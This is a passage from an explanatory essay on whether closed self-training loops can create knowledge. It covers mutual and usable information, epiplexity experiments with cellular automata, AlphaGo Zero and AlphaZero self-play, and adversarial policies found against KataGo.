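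An experimenter's choices also add outside information. Choosing one of k options adds at most log₂ k bits, so keeping the best of ten runs adds up to 3.3 bits, and choosing which of 15 rounds to stop at adds up to 3.9. For example, the R-Zero loop peaked at round 4 on problems that weren't used in its training. Keeping the round 4 model for that reason uses information from the answers to those problems.

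A few bits of external information can matter a lot. The model whose misleading evidence makes its best guess right only 20% of the time would need just one bit, indicating that this kind of evidence points the wrong way, to reach 80% accuracy on this coin and every other coin with the same kind of evidence. If researchers run ten closed loops, test them all and publish the best, their selection adds a small external signal, so the published model did not come from a fully closed loop.

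The effect of such bits is easy to follow in an experiment by Zenil and colleagues. They listed 11,250 simple rules that each generate a sequence of zeros and ones, and chose 48 as targets. A search program was given the first eight digits of a target's sequence and selected a rule that fitted them. It received one more digit in each of 14 further cycles, in one of three ways. In the closed loop, the digit came from the currently selected rule. In the second loop, it came from a random position in the true sequence. In the third, it came from the position in the true sequence where the leading candidate rules' predictions were most evenly split.

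| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Correct rule found | Average cycles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selected rule itself | 0.538 | 1 of 48 | 14.69 |
| The true sequence, random position | 0.990 | 42 of 48 | 7.25 |
| The true sequence, most disputed position | 1.000 | 48 of 48 | 5.04 |

The averages count a target as 15 cycles if the search never found its rule. The loops with true digits gained 0.452 and 0.462 in accuracy over the closed loop, which stayed close to its starting accuracy. All three loops fitted their accepted digits perfectly throughout, so internal agreement didn't show which loops were improving.

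The closed loop fails by design because a selected rule can never conflict with digits it produced itself, so those digits can't rule it out. The other two loops succeed mostly because they receive enough information to identify the rule. Picking out one rule from 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits. The opening digits supply at most eight bits, and the next 14 digits can easily supply the rest. Digits at the most disputed positions identify the rule faster because each carries close to a full bit, while a digit at a random position may already be predictable.

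The experiment therefore illustrates the formula well for knowledge that is absent at the start, but it only partly applies to language models. The comparison used no language model, the list of candidates always contained the truth, and the true digits contained no errors. A checker that marks long answers from a weak model may supply only thousandths of a bit per verdict. The experiment also does not test implied knowledge, because the missing digits did not follow from the first eight.

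### When the checker only computes

A program interpreter runs code and returns the result. If the code multiplies 43 by 37, a model that knows the rules of the programming language could work out the result from the code. If the code reads a file, queries a website or measures its own running time on a particular machine, the interpreter returns facts that the model could not have derived. Tests written by people add information about what a program is supposed to do, which the interpreter applies when it runs them.

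A proof checker such as Lean checks whether every step of a formal proof follows the rules of logic. The proof and the rules determine its verdict, so I(X;S | Z_t) is zero for a model that has learned the rules, just as it was for the digit of π. Taken literally, Li and colleagues' formula therefore excludes proof checkers, which they give as a leading example of an external signal.

Zenil and colleagues avoid the problem by using another criterion. They call a loop closed when its targets, evidence and judgements all come from the same model, with no independent test of correctness. They count the proof checker Lean as external because it can reject a proof however confident the model is. They also count the rules of chess as external for a program that generates all its own games.

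Liu and colleagues would call much the same process thinking. They hold that when a model uses the same parameters to set, solve and mark tasks, it creates no new information in Shannon's sense, but can make more of the existing information learnable. Some tasks are much easier in one direction than in the other. For example, a model can multiply 37 by 43, ask another copy of itself to factor 1591, and mark the attempt against the factors it started with. The copy can learn something about factoring this way without help from an outsider.

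These accounts mostly agree about what will happen in a given loop but differ over where to draw its boundary. "External" covers two separate questions: whether the checker supplies facts the model lacks, and whether it does computation the model does not do reliably. One way to separate them is to ask whether the base model could have written the checker itself. If it could, the checker adds computation but no new facts. If the model would have got some of the rules wrong, the developer's code supplies those rules, but the information it adds is limited to roughly the length of the code, however many verdicts it gives. Measurements of the outside world have no such limit, since each can reveal something new.

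The two questions also lead to different rankings of signals. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks signals by reliability, from formal verifiers, which guarantee correctness, down to a model's assessment of itself. It reports that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order. This is a judgement about a young literature (74% of the papers date from 2026), not a measured effect, but it fits the evidence from self-written tests. Ranking signals by how much information they add that the model lacked would give quite a different order, because a proof checker adds very little and a fallible eyewitness may add a lot. Even a perfectly reliable checker can test the wrong thing, for example if someone has mistranslated a conjecture into formal language.

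Schaul draws the boundary more widely still and puts the checker inside the closed system. In his definition, the system has no inputs or outputs. It contains an agent that learns, and an observer outside measures the agent's performance but cannot pass the results back. The agent has to learn from stand-ins inside the system, such as a reward function or a critic. Schaul gives three conditions for continued improvement:

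- **Feedback:** the internal scores must be informative and must stay aligned with what the observer wants.
- **Coverage:** the agent must keep generating data that is varied enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- **Scale:** there must be enough computing power and memory.

Good feedback does not make up for poor coverage, since a critic cannot reward behaviour that the agent never produces.

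His example is a system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. It contains an agent, Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a growing store of smaller results. The agent earns a point for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection. Over time it learns to break theorems into reusable parts. Eventually the system finds the proof, and the observer stops it.

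Schaul argues that a closed system of this general kind, working in language, can go far beyond its initial data and knowledge. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because his system starts with Lean and the collection of theorems as well as the model. The limit is the information in all of them together, and a proof that follows from the axioms is within it. Schaul also makes a stronger claim, that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if the three conditions hold. For absent facts, however, the feedback condition already assumes the information that the loop was supposed to gain. If the observer wants the agent to know a stranger's birthday, for example, aligned feedback would have to score the true date above the others, so the date would have to be in the system from the start.

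Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, and that no current way of training language models provides good enough feedback for his purpose. He proposes that agents play many narrow "language games", each with written rules and a score, because a reliable score is easier to design for a narrow game than for everything at once. Another critic would judge which games are worth playing, possibly after the agent has tried them. He concedes that if the agent also invents the games, the process as a whole no longer has a well-defined score, and that it is an open question whether a substitute, such as the agent's rate of learning, would keep the process on course.

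## How computation makes implied knowledge usable

Shannon's measure of information leaves out the time needed to decode a message because he designed it to find limits on communication that no code could beat. But a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can hold information that it has no practical way to use.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But with limited computing power, someone who intercepts them without the key learns almost nothing. Cryptographers have therefore long asked what an adversary with limited computing power could learn.

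### The factors of a large number

Suppose someone picks two random 1,024-bit primes (a little over 300 decimal digits each), multiplies them and publishes the product. There are about 2^1013 primes of that length, so each factor has a little over 1,000 bits of entropy. A number has only one prime factorization, so the product removes all of this uncertainty, and anyone who has read it has complete information about the factors in Shannon's sense.

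In practice, the reader is hardly better off than before. A computer that had tried a billion billion primes every second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 2^118 of the 2^1013 primes. Much better methods exist, but no published method could factor a number of this size on ordinary computers in a feasible time. But a laptop can multiply the two primes in a tiny fraction of a second, and a single division confirms a proposed factor.

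Finzi and colleagues use this example to show that order matters to a reader with limited time. Suppose a model has to predict a text that lists the two primes and then their product. Each prime takes about 1,000 bits to encode, and the product takes none because the model can calculate it. If the product comes first, it takes roughly 2,000 bits, since it looks much like any other large number without small factors. The first prime then takes about another 1,000 bits because the model can't practically factor the product, and the second prime takes none. The total is about 3,000 bits instead of about 2,000, although Shannon's theory gives the same total for both orders. These figures assume that factoring is as hard as it appears, which nobody has proved.

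A model in a self-training loop can choose large primes, multiply them and train on the results, as it can with 37 and 43. But no number of correct examples will help it factor a number that someone else has published unless there is a feasible method for it to learn.

### The scandal of deduction

A version of this problem arises in logic. On one standard account, a statement's information consists of the possibilities it rules out. The conclusion of a valid argument rules out only possibilities that the premises already rule out, so a proof never adds information. The logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" in *Logic, Language-Games and Information* (1973), because people plainly learn from proofs.

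Hintikka worked with first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some", which can describe the possible kinds of world in more or less detail. The amount of detail, which he called *depth*, depends on how many individuals the description relates to one another at once. Some descriptions contain a contradiction that only shows up at a greater depth. In measuring *surface information*, Hintikka counted such a description as a possibility until the contradiction appeared. In measuring *depth information*, he excluded every contradictory description, even if no one had noticed the contradiction.

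A proof can therefore increase surface information by ruling out possibilities that only seemed open, but it does not change depth information. No program can calculate depth information in general, because no program can decide for every first-order statement whether it is contradictory.

Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009) that the scandal remains for propositional logic, the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not". Hintikka's two measures coincide there, so by those measures a propositional argument would still teach nobody anything. Yet an argument about 100 separate statements involves 2^100 combinations of true and false, and no known method checks all such arguments quickly.

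D'Agostino and Floridi grade arguments by how much the reasoner has to suppose. A reasoner can infer B from "A or B" and "not A" using only the premises. To infer C from "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C", she has to suppose A, then suppose B, and notice that C follows either way. They call these temporary assumptions *virtual information*, meaning information she doesn't actually have. Each level of their hierarchy allows one more layer of nested assumptions. Any fixed level has a reasonably fast procedure, but higher levels take more computation, and no single level covers all valid arguments.

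Both schemes explain how someone's knowledge can imply a conclusion that is still new to her. But they deal with proofs, while a language model mostly makes uncertain predictions.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues measure information by how much it helps a particular kind of reader to predict something. They describe the reader by a set V of prediction methods, for example all neural networks of a certain size. Each method f takes an observation x, or no observation at all, and assigns a probability to every possible value y of the quantity to be predicted. V also has to let the reader ignore the observation. The reader's uncertainty is the average surprise under the best method in V:

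H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of log₂ 1/f[x](y).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the reader has no observation. The *usable information* that X provides about Y is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible method, this equals Shannon's mutual information. The arrow shows direction, which matters when V is limited. A reader with limited time can get all the information about a product from its two prime factors, but very little about either prime from the product.

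Processing can increase usable information. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records the results, and a reader who can see only the first entry has to predict whether the coins match. The first result doesn't help predict a match, so the usable information is zero, although the full record holds one bit about the answer. If a program replaces the first entry with "same" or "different", the usable information rises to one bit. Xu and colleagues make the same point about decryption, which greatly increases what a limited reader can predict from a message.

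Computation can increase the usable information in data. Some researchers describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, but that theorem still holds for mutual information, which is a different quantity.

It has limits of its own. Processing data and then applying a fast method to the result is, taken together, one way of predicting from the original data. It therefore cannot do better on average than a reader with unlimited time. For any processing t,

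H_V(Y | t(X)) ≥ H(Y | X).

Xu and colleagues also prove that if X and Y are independent, X contains no usable information about Y for any reader. Computation therefore cannot make absent facts usable. For implied facts, such as a digit of π, H(Y | X) is zero, so the bound does not rule out predicting Y with certainty.

Which knowledge counts as usable also depends on how long the model may take to answer. If V contains only the answers a model can give immediately, the model can reach answers outside V by reasoning in writing. Training on those answers, called amortization, can then teach the model to give them immediately.

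Finzi and colleagues object that V limits the time a prediction takes but not the time needed to find the best method. A set of fast methods might include a factoring method that no training procedure would ever discover. They also point out that the measure records how unpredictable something remains, but not how much the reader had to learn to predict it.

### Separating structure from apparent randomness

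Their own measure comes from data compression. Suppose a sender wants to transmit a dataset in as few bits as possible. She can first send a program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, and then send the actual dataset in a code that uses short messages for likely datasets and long ones for unlikely ones. The average length of this *two-part code* is

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E stands for the average over datasets. A more complicated program is worth sending only if it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first.

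Finzi and colleagues allow only programs that can generate samples and calculate probabilities within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that gives the shortest total. They define

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the *epiplexity* of the data, short for "epistemic complexity", and H_T is its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity is the amount of structure worth learning for a reader with time T, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to that reader afterwards.

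Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and a program needs 30 extra bits to encode this bias. For a record of 1,000 tosses, the extra bits reduce the total length, because the second part shrinks from 1,000 bits to about 469. For ten tosses they would save only about five bits, so the best program leaves them out. The same regularity therefore adds to a record's epiplexity only if the record is long enough. Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, and a string such as 010101… has very little of either.

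The clearest proof that computation can change these quantities involves a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random seed of k bits into a string of n bits. No test that runs in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, can tell such strings from real coin tosses with more than a tiny advantage ε. The output's Shannon entropy is at most k, because the seed determines everything. For a reader limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that

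n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. If ε is small enough, a million-bit output from a 256-bit seed has a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and practically no epiplexity.

The proof turns any program that compresses the generator's output into a test that distinguishes that output from real coin tosses. To save at least t bits on an n-bit string, a program P has to give it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to 1, so P can do this for at most 2^(n−t) of the 2^n possible strings, and a string of real coin tosses is one of them with a probability of at most 2^−t. For the generator's output, that probability can be at most 2^−t + ε, because otherwise checking whether P saves t bits would tell the two apart. Adding up these bounds for every t from 1 to n shows that P saves at most 1 + nε bits on average, so only a very short program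 can save more bits than it takes to send.

In this case, computation has created nearly a million bits of apparent randomness but nothing that a model could learn. The result also depends on the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe that these functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

Finzi and colleagues prove much less about structure. Under a similar assumption, they show that some datasets have epiplexity that keeps growing with their length, but they can guarantee only logarithmic growth, which they call very modest. They think it likely that a short program's output can have far more epiplexity than the program has bits, but they don't prove it. The claim that computation can create a lot of learnable structure therefore rests on experiments.

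### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

It isn't practical to search through all possible programs, so researchers train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from the training runs. They record the network's loss on each new piece of data, which is its surprise before it has trained on that piece. They then add up how far each loss exceeds the final network's loss:

S_T ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)).

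Z_i is the i-th piece of data, P_i is the network just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the final network. On a graph, the sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss on five batches of 1,000 tokens averages 5, 4, 3.5, 3.2 and 3 bits per token, and the final network's loss is 3, the estimate is 2,000 + 1,000 + 500 + 200 + 0 = 3,700 bits. The area is small for noise, because the loss stays flat, and for a simple pattern, because the loss drops only briefly. It is large when the loss falls steadily for a long time.

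Finzi and colleagues explain that the loss-curve method isn't rigorous because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not be an upper bound on anything. The short description it points to might also take longer than T to run. They have another method that avoids both problems but takes two to ten times as long. A student network trains on samples from a teacher network, and the researchers count the bits needed to specify those samples to someone who already has the student. The loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank similar datasets in the same order, so the estimates are more useful for comparing datasets than as absolute amounts.

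### Experiments with simple rules

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to test whether computation can create learnable structure. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. Each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values can combine in eight ways, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules.

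The researchers used rows of 64 cells. They started each row in a random state, ran it for 1,000 steps to get past its atypical early states, and used the result as the input. For each of three rules, they trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the row 48 steps later. They tried 30 combinations of width and depth per rule and estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of output.

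| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low | Falls quickly, then levels off |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | High | Low | Makes no progress |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High | Keeps falling slowly |

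In all three cases the input completely determines the output, so once the input is known, the output has no uncertainty in Shannon's sense. The rules are equally short and were run for the same number of steps, so the differences come from what the steps do. Under rule 15, 48 steps move the whole pattern 48 places to the right. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel and collide in regular ways, and a network can gradually learn to follow them. A loop that generates its own data therefore needs the right kind of computation as well as enough of it. Finzi and colleagues advise against transformations that are simple and quick to reverse, because these can add very little.

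In another experiment, networks had to learn to do something that the program generating the data never did. The program took a random row of 32 cells and applied rule 30 four times. The network saw the original row with the first 0 to 5 cells missing and had to predict the final row. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, where the reader has to work out who did it but the author can choose the murderer first.

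The loss settled at h bits, the uncertainty left by the missing cells. The computing needed to get there grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network checked all 2^h possibilities against each new cell. The estimated epiplexity also rose with h. The networks had learned to reason backwards, although the program that generated the data only ran the rule forwards.

A model with little computing time may have to learn structure that a model with more time does not need. Finzi and colleagues showed this by training networks to predict the state of rule 54 after 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. With limited computing, direct prediction gave the shorter total code, and epiplexity rose as the networks learned more of the travelling patterns. Beyond a certain computing budget, writing out the intermediate rows abruptly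 began to give the shorter total code, and epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers think these networks had learned the rule itself, which is short. Similarly, a short program could play perfect chess if it had time to try every continuation, whereas AlphaZero's networks have tens of millions of parameters.

### Whether anything new was created

A sceptic may reply that none of this is new, because the rule and the starting row already implied every later row. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, takes this view, arguing that processing can make existing information more usable but cannot create new information. Xu and colleagues and Finzi and colleagues instead describe computation as creating information.

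The disagreement is largely about what "information" means. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as a generalization of Shannon's measure that depends on the observer. Under this definition, both statements can be true, because the same rows of cells can be new to one observer and not to another.

The objection does not show that training on such data is pointless. If it did, decrypting a message or proving a theorem would be pointless too. That conclusion would follow only for a reader who could draw every consequence without any computation, and no language model can do that.

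But computation only draws out the consequences of what a closed loop started with, and some of those consequences may be false. Epiplexity would not reveal which ones, because it measures structure rather than truth. A long, internally consistent description of an invented country could have high epiplexity, even though a model could learn nothing about a real country from it.

### Whether the structure is useful

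Even structure that accurately describes its source may not help with a given task. For example, a model that has learned how the patterns of rule 54 collide may be no better at chemistry. Finzi and colleagues say that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any specific task, because the measure ignores what the structure is about.

Their chess experiment gives mixed evidence. They trained some networks on game records with the moves first and the final position last, and others on records with the final position first. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but inferring the moves from the position is harder, and records in the harder order had higher epiplexity. They then fine-tuned both kinds of network on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The networks trained on the harder order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better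 at solving chess puzzles.

*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) calls the idea that high-epiplexity data helps with new tasks "largely untested". The researchers trained small language models on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between the text's estimated epiplexity and the models' average score on seven tasks. This is weak evidence because there are only five data points. It also isn't an independent check, since two of the five researchers worked on the original paper.

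They also used estimated epiplexity to decide which kinds of text a model should train on next. At 1.3 billion parameters, this gave an average score of 43.3% on ten tasks, compared with 42.8% for the best existing method they tested and 42.2% without any selection. At 124 million parameters, it scored 39.5%, almost the same as the existing method's 39.4%.

Another of their experiments is nearly a closed loop. A generator and a learner both started as copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The generator wrote text and the learner trained on it. The generator was rewarded for how much each round of training reduced the learner's loss on the text generated so far, an estimate of the gain in epiplexity. No outside checker was involved. The researchers then fine-tuned the learner on labelled examples of seven language tasks, so outside information entered before the final test.

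The average score was 76.7, compared with 73.9 for GPT-2 fine-tuned the same way without generated text. Most of the gain came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, on which the original model's results varied widely between runs. Without that task, the average rises by only about 0.6 points. Training on text from an unchanged copy of GPT-2 brought the seven-task average to 76.0, so rewarding epiplexity added little to the effect of training on generated text. The learner also became worse at predicting ordinary web text.

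When Su and colleagues ran the loop with randomly initialised networks instead of GPT-2, the average score fell by 0.3 points, which they regard as no real change. Any gain from the generated text in the main experiment depended on what GPT-2 had already learned from text written by people.

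## Self-play under the rules of a game

Randomly initialised networks have reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against themselves. Their training also used the rules of the game, which determine what each move does and who wins.

### A game with a pile of stones

Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A learner is given these rules but no examples of play. It keeps a table with an entry for every pile size from 0 to 20 stones, showing whether the player to move can force a win. At first the table is blank except for the empty pile, which is marked as a loss because the opponent has just taken the last stone.

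The learner then goes through the table repeatedly. For each pile, it tries every legal move and looks up the resulting pile. If some move leaves a loss for the opponent, the learner stores a win. If every move leaves a win for the opponent, it stores a loss. Otherwise it leaves the entry blank until the next pass.

| Pass | New entries | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 are wins | The player can take the whole pile |
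| 2 | 4 is a loss | Every move leaves 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5, 6 and 7 are wins | The player can leave 4 |
| 4 | 8 is a loss | Every move leaves 5, 6 or 7 |

After ten passes the table is complete, with losses at 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. Larger multiples of four are losses too, because no move leads from one multiple of four to another, while from any other pile a player can reach one by taking the remainder after division by four. A learner that replaces its table with this rule can immediately find the right move for a pile of 1,000,003 stones, which is to take three. Filling in the table that far would have taken about half a million passes.

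Before the first move of a 20-stone game, a player who stored no results might have to work through a large share of the 121,415 ways the game can go. Filling in the table of results from the smallest pile up takes only 57 look-ups.

The learner would end up with the same table if it started from random guesses instead of blanks. The first pass corrects piles 1 to 3, because a player can empty those in one move. The second pass corrects 4, and later passes correct the larger piles in turn. Only the entry for the empty pile has to be right from the start. If the learner wrongly treated an empty pile as a win for the player whose turn it is, it would find losses at 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. This table would be consistent, but for a different game, in which whoever takes the last stone loses.

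### How AlphaGo Zero plays and trains

In Go, players place black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. There are far too many positions to store in a table, so a program needs a neural network that can also evaluate positions it has not seen before. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first trained its network on the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random parameters and used no human games.

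Its network takes a position s and returns a probability for each possible move and a value v. The value estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations in many short simulations. A simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search hasn't evaluated yet. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move on the path. For each move a, the search keeps the network's original probability P(s,a), the number of visits N(s,a) and the average value Q(s,a). At each step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest

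Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where the sum counts the visits to all moves from s, and the constant c controls how widely the search explores. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as a move collects visits.

Suppose there are only two legal moves, c is 1, and the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. In the simulations, A has an average value of 0.10 and B 0.25. A gets seven of the first ten visits because the network gives it a higher probability, but only about 42 of the first 100 and about 205 of the first 1,600. B therefore gets about 87% of the 1,600 visits.

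AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move during training. For the first 30 moves of a game, it chose moves at random, with probability proportional to how often the search had visited each one. After that, it played the most visited move. It also added noise to the network's probabilities so that the search might try any legal move. When a game ended, the program scored the final position by the rules.

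Every position then became a training example with two targets, the search's share of visits for each move, written t(a), and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. With p(a) for the network's own probabilities and θ for its parameters, training reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ_a t(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖².

The squared difference pushes the value estimate towards the actual result. The sum is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's shares. In the example with two moves, the sum is about 1.43 before training and would fall to 0.39 if the network matched the search exactly. The remaining term keeps the parameters small, which makes the network less likely to fit chance features of particular games.

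The updated network then guides the search in the next games. AlphaGo Zero generated games in batches of 25,000 with its best network so far, and replaced that network only when a newer one won more than 55% of 400 games against it. AlphaZero, a more general version that also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess), skipped this test and always used the latest network.

### Why the search can teach the network

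Search improves on the network partly because it applies the rules exactly. It looks at positions that would actually arise, which are closer to the end of the game and often easier to judge. If a simulation reaches the end, the rules supply the result and the network's evaluation isn't needed. Search also averages over many positions, which tends to cancel errors in the network's evaluations, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

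Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, gave Leela Chess Zero, an open program that follows AlphaZero's design, a position in which White can force checkmate in two moves by giving up the queen. The network gave the queen move a probability of 16% and another move 61%. The search switched to the queen move after only 11 positions and found the checkmate after 15.

Training on the search's visit counts amortizes the search, because the network learns to produce in one step an answer that previously took 1,600 simulations. The next search then starts from this better first guess. In its final tests, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale with search and 3,055 with the network alone. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. Even without search, the network nearly matched the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144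 with search.

Search improves play only if the network's value estimates are accurate enough, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes. The search averages these estimates, but averaging cannot remove an error that many related positions share. In another of Zhou and Riis's chess positions, Leela Chess Zero missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions, because its network had directed the search to other moves.

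A program can also learn from self-play without search during training. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a program called QZero this way. Starting without human data, QZero reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's after five months on seven graphics processors. This suggests that a program can learn from the exact results of games even when no search supplies better moves to copy.

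### What the loops achieved

The following results are from the two 2017 papers. For AlphaZero, they are the figures in the preprint.

| Program | Self-play games | Training time | Result in a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which started from human games |
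| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero after its first run |

Stockfish was a leading chess program, and Elmo was a leading shogi program. AlphaZero trained quickly largely because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games.

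AlphaGo Zero found many standard corner sequences that human players had developed over centuries, and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), it moved from beginners' sequences to advanced ones in a progression that Go players recognise from their own learning. AlphaZero also found each of the 12 most popular human chess openings on its own.

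In a *ladder*, one player chases a group of stones across the board. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only late in training. The rules determine how a ladder ends just as they determine a capture on the next move, but the result depends on distant stones and may take dozens of moves to appear.

### What came from outside

AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go, which fit on a page. Silver and colleagues list everything else they built into it: a scoring method that works on unfinished positions, the 19 × 19 layout of the network's input, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. They also tuned the search settings to improve the program's play. AlphaZero dropped the symmetries and almost all of the game-specific tuning.

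The rules of Go, the training code, the starting network and the random numbers together fix the outcome of every game. The 4.9 million games therefore added computation but no information, even though each outcome can hold up to one bit. This is true whether or not we count the rules as external. The network stored some results of that computation, and Finzi and colleagues count these as learnable structure.

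AlphaGo Zero gained knowledge that the rules of Go already implied. For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human players. This network predicted professionals' moves and results better than AlphaGo Zero's did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. The rules determine which moves win, but not people's habits, fashionable openings or mistakes, so more self-play would not reveal these, except where people happen to play the best move.

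### Positions the loop rarely visits

Even for questions that the rules settle, self-play trains the model only on positions that occur in its own games. Zhou and Riis call a player a *champion* if it gets the best possible result from the start of a game, and an *expert* if it finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach.

They illustrate this with Nim, where players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose there is one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking the heap of two, because that leaves an even number of single counters and each later move removes exactly one. A program that has memorised this opening wins every game when it moves first. But it may never have learned what to do when the heap of two is still there with, say, 57 single counters. The winning move is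 then to take one counter from the heap of two, which leaves 58 single counters.

Even with exact rules, exact results and varied positions, self-play can fail if the network cannot learn the pattern that connects the rules to the results. This can happen in Nim. A simple calculation with binary numbers gives the winner of any Nim position, yet Zhou and Riis report that an AlphaZero-style program became proficient only with fewer than ten heaps. On large boards, its network judged positions no better than chance. They attribute this mainly to neural networks having difficulty learning whether a count is odd or even. Wrong value estimates then make the search less accurate, and the search gives the network poor training targets. A table would not have this problem, but it would need an entry for every position.

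Go is harder to cover than any of these examples. It has approximately 10^172 possible positions, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games, at no more than 722 moves each, contain at most 21 billion positions. The network has to generalise from these to all the others.

Wang and colleagues looked for places where this fails in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. There were reasons to expect few serious weaknesses, because in theory an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy no opponent can exploit, and a program that constantly plays a strong opponent should find its own easy mistakes.

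Researchers trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The best opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, it still lost 72% of the time. Yet the same opponent loses to human amateurs, so it had found a specific gap in KataGo's knowledge without learning to play Go well. More search gave limited protection, presumably because the search relied on a network that misjudged all positions of this kind. Other strong Go programs had the same weakness.

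### Attempts at repair

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to close the gap.

KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, starting a small share of self-play games from positions like those in which the program had failed. The updated networks defended well against the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained new opponents, and one won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. In this repair, people supplied information about which positions to play from. The rules already determined the right moves in those positions, and self-play could find them once it started there.

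In another repair, the researchers trained a version of KataGo and an opponent in turn for nine rounds. With enough search, the final program won most games against every earlier opponent. But the last opponent, trained with about a quarter as much computation as the program, won 42% of games when the program used 65,536 search steps per move. The defence helped somewhat. A separate new opponent won 81% of games when the program used 512 steps per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Finding weaknesses took 18 times as much computation as training against them.

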